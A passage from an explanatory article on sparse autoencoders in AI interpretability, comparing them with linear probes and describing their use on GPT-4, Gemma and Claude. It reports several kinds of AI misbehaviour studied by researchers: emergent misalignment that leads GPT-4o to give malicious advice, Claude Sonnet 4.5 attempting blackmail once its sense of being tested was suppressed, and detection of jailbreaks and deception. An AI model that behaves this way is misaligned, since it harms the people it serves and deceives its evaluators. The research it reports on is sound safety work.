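Both figures can be true, as some invented round numbers show. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and zeroing raises it to 12. Recovering 98.2% of the difference still leaves the loss 0.18 above normal. That is tiny next to the full difference of 10, but a language model's loss falls so slowly with training compute that reducing it by 0.18 could take roughly ten times as much compute. The second measure is more informative because it compares the damage with differences between working models.

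By that measure, the dictionary missed a great deal, even though the team replaced only one layer. The experiments also used stretches of just 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues think may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Their main text gives the 10% figure only for the largest dictionary, so it doesn't show how much more of GPT-4's performance that dictionary preserved than smaller ones did.

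### Do wider dictionaries find more?

Anthropic's three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet showed that wider ones have latents for rarer concepts. OpenAI used a fixed set of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, covering properties such as sentiment and language. For each task, a program tried every latent as the only input to a simple classifier and recorded the lowest loss:

$$\min_{i,\,w,\,b}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[y\ln p_i + (1-y)\ln(1-p_i)\big], \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(wz_i+b)}}$$

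The label y is 1 or 0, z_i is the encoder's value for latent i before TopK, and w and b are fitted to the task. On GPT-2 small, wider dictionaries generally scored better, and their best latents clearly beat the best single coordinates of the residual stream. Several GPT-4 dictionaries also beat single coordinates.

This result is encouraging, but the test is not demanding. Single coordinates are a weak baseline, and a wider dictionary has more chances to score well because only its best latent counts. Gao and colleagues call the measure noisy and acknowledge that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

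Their other test measured how specific a latent's effects are. They deleted one latent at a time on GPT-2 small and recorded how the scores for all possible next tokens changed over 16 positions. If Δ is the list of M changes, the effective share of scores affected is

$$\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{\big(\sum_j |\Delta_j|\big)^2}{\sum_j \Delta_j^2}$$

This measure gives 25% when a deletion changes only one of four scores, and 100% when it changes all four equally. By this measure, deleting a latent affected 10–14% of scores, while deleting a coordinate of the residual stream affected about 60%. Wider dictionaries generally had latents with narrower effects. They also did better when N2G's token patterns replaced the latents' real values.

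These comparisons by width come from GPT-2 small, so they can't show what the last few doublings added on GPT-4. A larger dictionary also isn't necessarily closer to the model's true units of thought, if such units exist. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained small SAEs on the directions of larger ones. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The wide dictionary uses one latent for what three more general latents could describe, and neither description is uniquely correct. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a width to suit the task.

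Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. This is one reason researchers turned to practical tasks, where they can compare SAEs directly with other methods.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts

In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals. In March 2025, it announced that it was giving fundamental SAE research lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests to the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

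Researchers compared SAEs with a *linear probe*, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates of an activation, with weights learned from labelled examples. They expected the probe to do well on familiar data. But a classifier built from a few meaningful latents might do better on unfamiliar data, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

The training set had 4,046 prompts, with another 1,014 for validation. A separate set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used different jailbreaks. The team also added harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words in a harmful instruction. They mainly measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one.

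The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar set. The best single latent didn't fit the training data well. Classifiers that used around 20 latents did, and they worked on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set, the opposite of what the team had expected. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap.

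A further experiment separated two possible causes. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAEs' full reconstructions, so the probes could use every active latent. These were the drops in performance compared with probes on the original activations:

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Similar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
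| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The reconstructions had therefore lost information that mattered most on unfamiliar prompts. Choosing too few latents can't explain this, because these probes weren't limited to a few.

Smith and colleagues considered several other explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The dictionary may represent the right concepts badly or lack some of them. It may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, in which case restricting a classifier to a few latents wouldn't help it choose the right ones.

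A wider dictionary could help if concepts were missing, but nobody appears to have repeated the test with tens of millions of latents. Fine-tuning on chat data improved results without adding latents, which suggests that width wasn't the only problem.

### Other comparisons with simple methods

The DeepMind team based its change of direction on more than one experiment. Smith and colleagues describe their own results as disheartening but not enough to justify the change, and they also cite negative results elsewhere on probing, steering and removing knowledge from a model. Apollo Research, for example, found that linear probes beat SAE-based ones at detecting deceptive behaviour.

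*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test of probing, comparing methods across many datasets and under difficult conditions. According to Smith and colleagues' summary, SAE probes outperformed other methods only rarely, mainly when many training labels were wrong and possibly when there were few examples.

A method that performs worse on average can still be useful if it performs better in recognisable cases, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested adding SAEs to a set of ordinary probes. SAEs performed better on some individual datasets, but adding them gave no consistent improvement over the ordinary probes alone.

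*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising early results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once its two lead authors found a strong baseline, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win". They also suspect that reconstruction loss is a poor guide to performance on practical tasks. If so, the scaling laws that laboratories used to plan their largest runs don't reliably predict how useful an SAE will be.

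To steer a model with an SAE, a researcher adds a latent's direction to the model's activations, as Anthropic did with the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (2025) measured how well different methods can make a model work a chosen concept into its answers, and simple baselines did better than SAEs. This is a serious problem for steering as a practical use of SAEs, because anyone can ask a model to mention a topic without using a dictionary.

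Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut this in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used labelled examples to select and label the latents, their SAEs came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small number of added weights. Even with only the parts of their selection process that relied solely on interpretability, they found latents with a surprisingly strong effect on the intended concept.

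Much of the original failure may therefore have come from choosing or labelling latents poorly. The dictionary may still not have been worth training, because anyone with labelled examples can fine-tune the model directly, and SAEs only came close to the performance of fine-tuning. The result does suggest that improving the labels could help and cost less than adding latents.

In probing experiments, Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAEs at detecting biology-related misuse, because its classifier could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Smith and colleagues got little benefit from the same technique, and suggest that the relevant information in their task was already concentrated in the token that ends the user's message. They also cite results from Kantamneni and colleagues showing that attention-based probes can combine information across a prompt about as well.

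### Tracing emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is a stronger case for SAEs. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to investigate why this happens in GPT-4o.

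Researchers trained a dictionary of 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer, using part of the model's original training text. They then fine-tuned copies of the model, each on 6,000 examples of bad code or of bad advice in an area such as health, law or car maintenance. A copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

The team searched for the cause in four steps:

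1. It ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and measured how much each latent's average activation had increased.
2. It ranked the latents by this increase across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000.
3. It steered GPT-4o with each of these latents and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misalignment, limiting incoherent answers to 10%.
4. It read the text that most activates those 10 and used a language model to help describe them.

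The most important latent represents what the team calls a "toxic persona". Adding its direction makes the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppresses misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The latent was active in every emergently misaligned model the team examined. Its activity was sometimes an earlier sign than the usual test of sampled answers that a training procedure would cause misalignment.

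This procedure avoids much of the work usually needed to label a dictionary. The researchers had to interpret only 10 of the 2.1 million latents, because they had already identified the ones that mattered by measuring the models.

The GPT-4o experiment found a cause using a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, an eighth as many as OpenAI's widest dictionary, which was trained on GPT-4 in 2024. If OpenAI's scaling rule for GPT-4 also applies to GPT-4o, training a dictionary of 16.8 million latents until it stops improving takes about 31 times as much compute as training one of 2.1 million. The experiment doesn't show whether 131,072 latents would have been enough, or whether 16.8 million would have revealed a more precise cause.

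The SAE helped with diagnosis and possibly with early warning. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour without needing a dictionary.

### SAEs in Anthropic's safety assessments

Anthropic studies the internal workings of new models as part of its safety assessments, which it publishes in system cards. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes how internal representations changed during training and reports experiments that suppressed the model's representations of being evaluated. Some of these experiments used *honeypot* scenarios, which give a model an apparent opportunity to misbehave.

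In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features among the "practical tools" it tried for investigating the model's behaviour. The others were attribution graphs and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations).

Two months later, Anthropic published the card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary, the company trained an SAE at a layer about two-thirds of the way through that model and used gradients to find the latents that causally affected its behaviour. The labels on these latents included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

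Anthropic's repeated use of SAEs is evidence that its researchers find them useful on current models. It is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, because a company that has already built the tools can apply them to a new model with little extra engineering work.

### Detection and discovery

The positive and negative results mostly concern different tasks. A linear probe needs labelled examples of something people already know to look for, while an SAE needs no labels and can reveal a concept that nobody had thought to test for. The team searching GPT-4o started with a known behaviour, but didn't have to guess that a toxic persona was behind it.

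Smith and colleagues accept this argument, partly because of an error in their own data. An SAE latent for question marks was one of the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, which led them to discover that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this difference before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to their linear probe's success. They doubt they would have noticed the problem from a linear probe alone, though reading the data by hand might have revealed it.

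Kantamneni and colleagues had a similar experience with a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent predicted grammaticality about as accurately as the dataset's own labels, because so many of the labels were wrong. But they could also find such problems without an SAE, for example by reading the text that a linear probe scores highest. Smith and colleagues think this method would probably have worked for them too.

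Discovery is also hard to score. Every prompt in a detection task has a right answer, while a useful discovery may happen only once and be hard to compare with what another method would have found. The verdict on SAEs therefore depends partly on the choice of tasks. Smith and colleagues admit that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, so their test was less decisive than they had expected. They object more broadly that if SAEs were a major advance, researchers should have found it easier to identify important tasks where SAEs clearly win.

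### Why DeepMind released another suite

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2 nine months after that announcement. The two decisions can be reconciled, because Smith and colleagues had become less excited about research to improve SAEs but still planned to use them as one tool among several. They expected SAEs to help investigate puzzling behaviour in models.

Training is the main expense, and once DeepMind has paid for a public suite of dictionaries, any number of researchers can use them without paying to train their own.

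Gemma Scope 2 also applied some of what the team had learned. It uses the Matryoshka method, which Smith and colleagues had praised as a modest change that seemed to reduce known faults. They had also shown that a penalty on very frequent latents, like the one in Gemma Scope 2, could remove most of them while making reconstruction only slightly worse. Their earlier dictionaries for chat-tuned Gemma had not been trained on the model's own replies, and they found that training on such replies improved the results on harmful prompts.

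They had also asked whether much cheaper training could produce dictionaries of acceptable quality. For someone who wants a working tool rather than a complete list of a model's concepts, making training cheaper may be a better use of engineering effort than building a dictionary ten times wider. Gemma Scope 2 covers more than the first suite, but its single-layer dictionaries are no wider.

### What the laboratories use now

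Smith and colleagues expected to move towards comparing models before and after training, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They also saw immediate uses for linear probes, which could monitor a deployed model for unsafe behaviour using very little compute.

Anthropic still trains dictionaries, but its most prominent interpretability work of 2026 doesn't depend on them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), published in July, introduced a study of which internal representations Claude can report and reason with. In the full paper, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the main tool is the *Jacobian lens*. It estimates how an activation at one layer would, on average, change the words the model produces now or later:

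$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here h_{ℓ,t} is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to convert its final activation into scores for every token. The average covers 1,000 prompts, all their tokens t, and every position t' from t onwards. The result is a ranked list of words, so nobody has to label anything.

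The lens requires one calculation per layer and no training. It stores d × d numbers for each layer, where d is the length of an activation. At GPT-3's activation size, that is about 151 million numbers per layer. A dictionary of 16.8 million latents has roughly 2,700 times as many.

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises tests. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, they suppressed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. Researchers had hoped to make this kind of discovery with SAEs.

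The team also compared tools for automated audits. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 investigated 18 claims about what a model was representing internally in six transcripts. It did modestly better with the Jacobian lens than with SAEs on four claims and worse on one. It did best overall with natural-language autoencoders, which turn activations into written descriptions, but they had an advantage because the correct answers came from an earlier study that used them.

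Gurnee and colleagues still used SAEs as an independent check. One of these dictionaries had about a million latents, compared with about 34 million in Anthropic's largest for Claude 3 Sonnet. They found that in some layers, the latents most closely aligned with the lens affected the next feed-forward block more strongly than the lens's own directions did. They take this as a sign that the lens captures only part of the structure they were looking for.

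The lens works poorly in roughly the first third of the model, and its basic form works only for concepts that fit in a single token. The few word directions active at one time account for less than 10% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping, which the team needed an SAE to identify. One example is a latent for the first digit of a page range in a citation.
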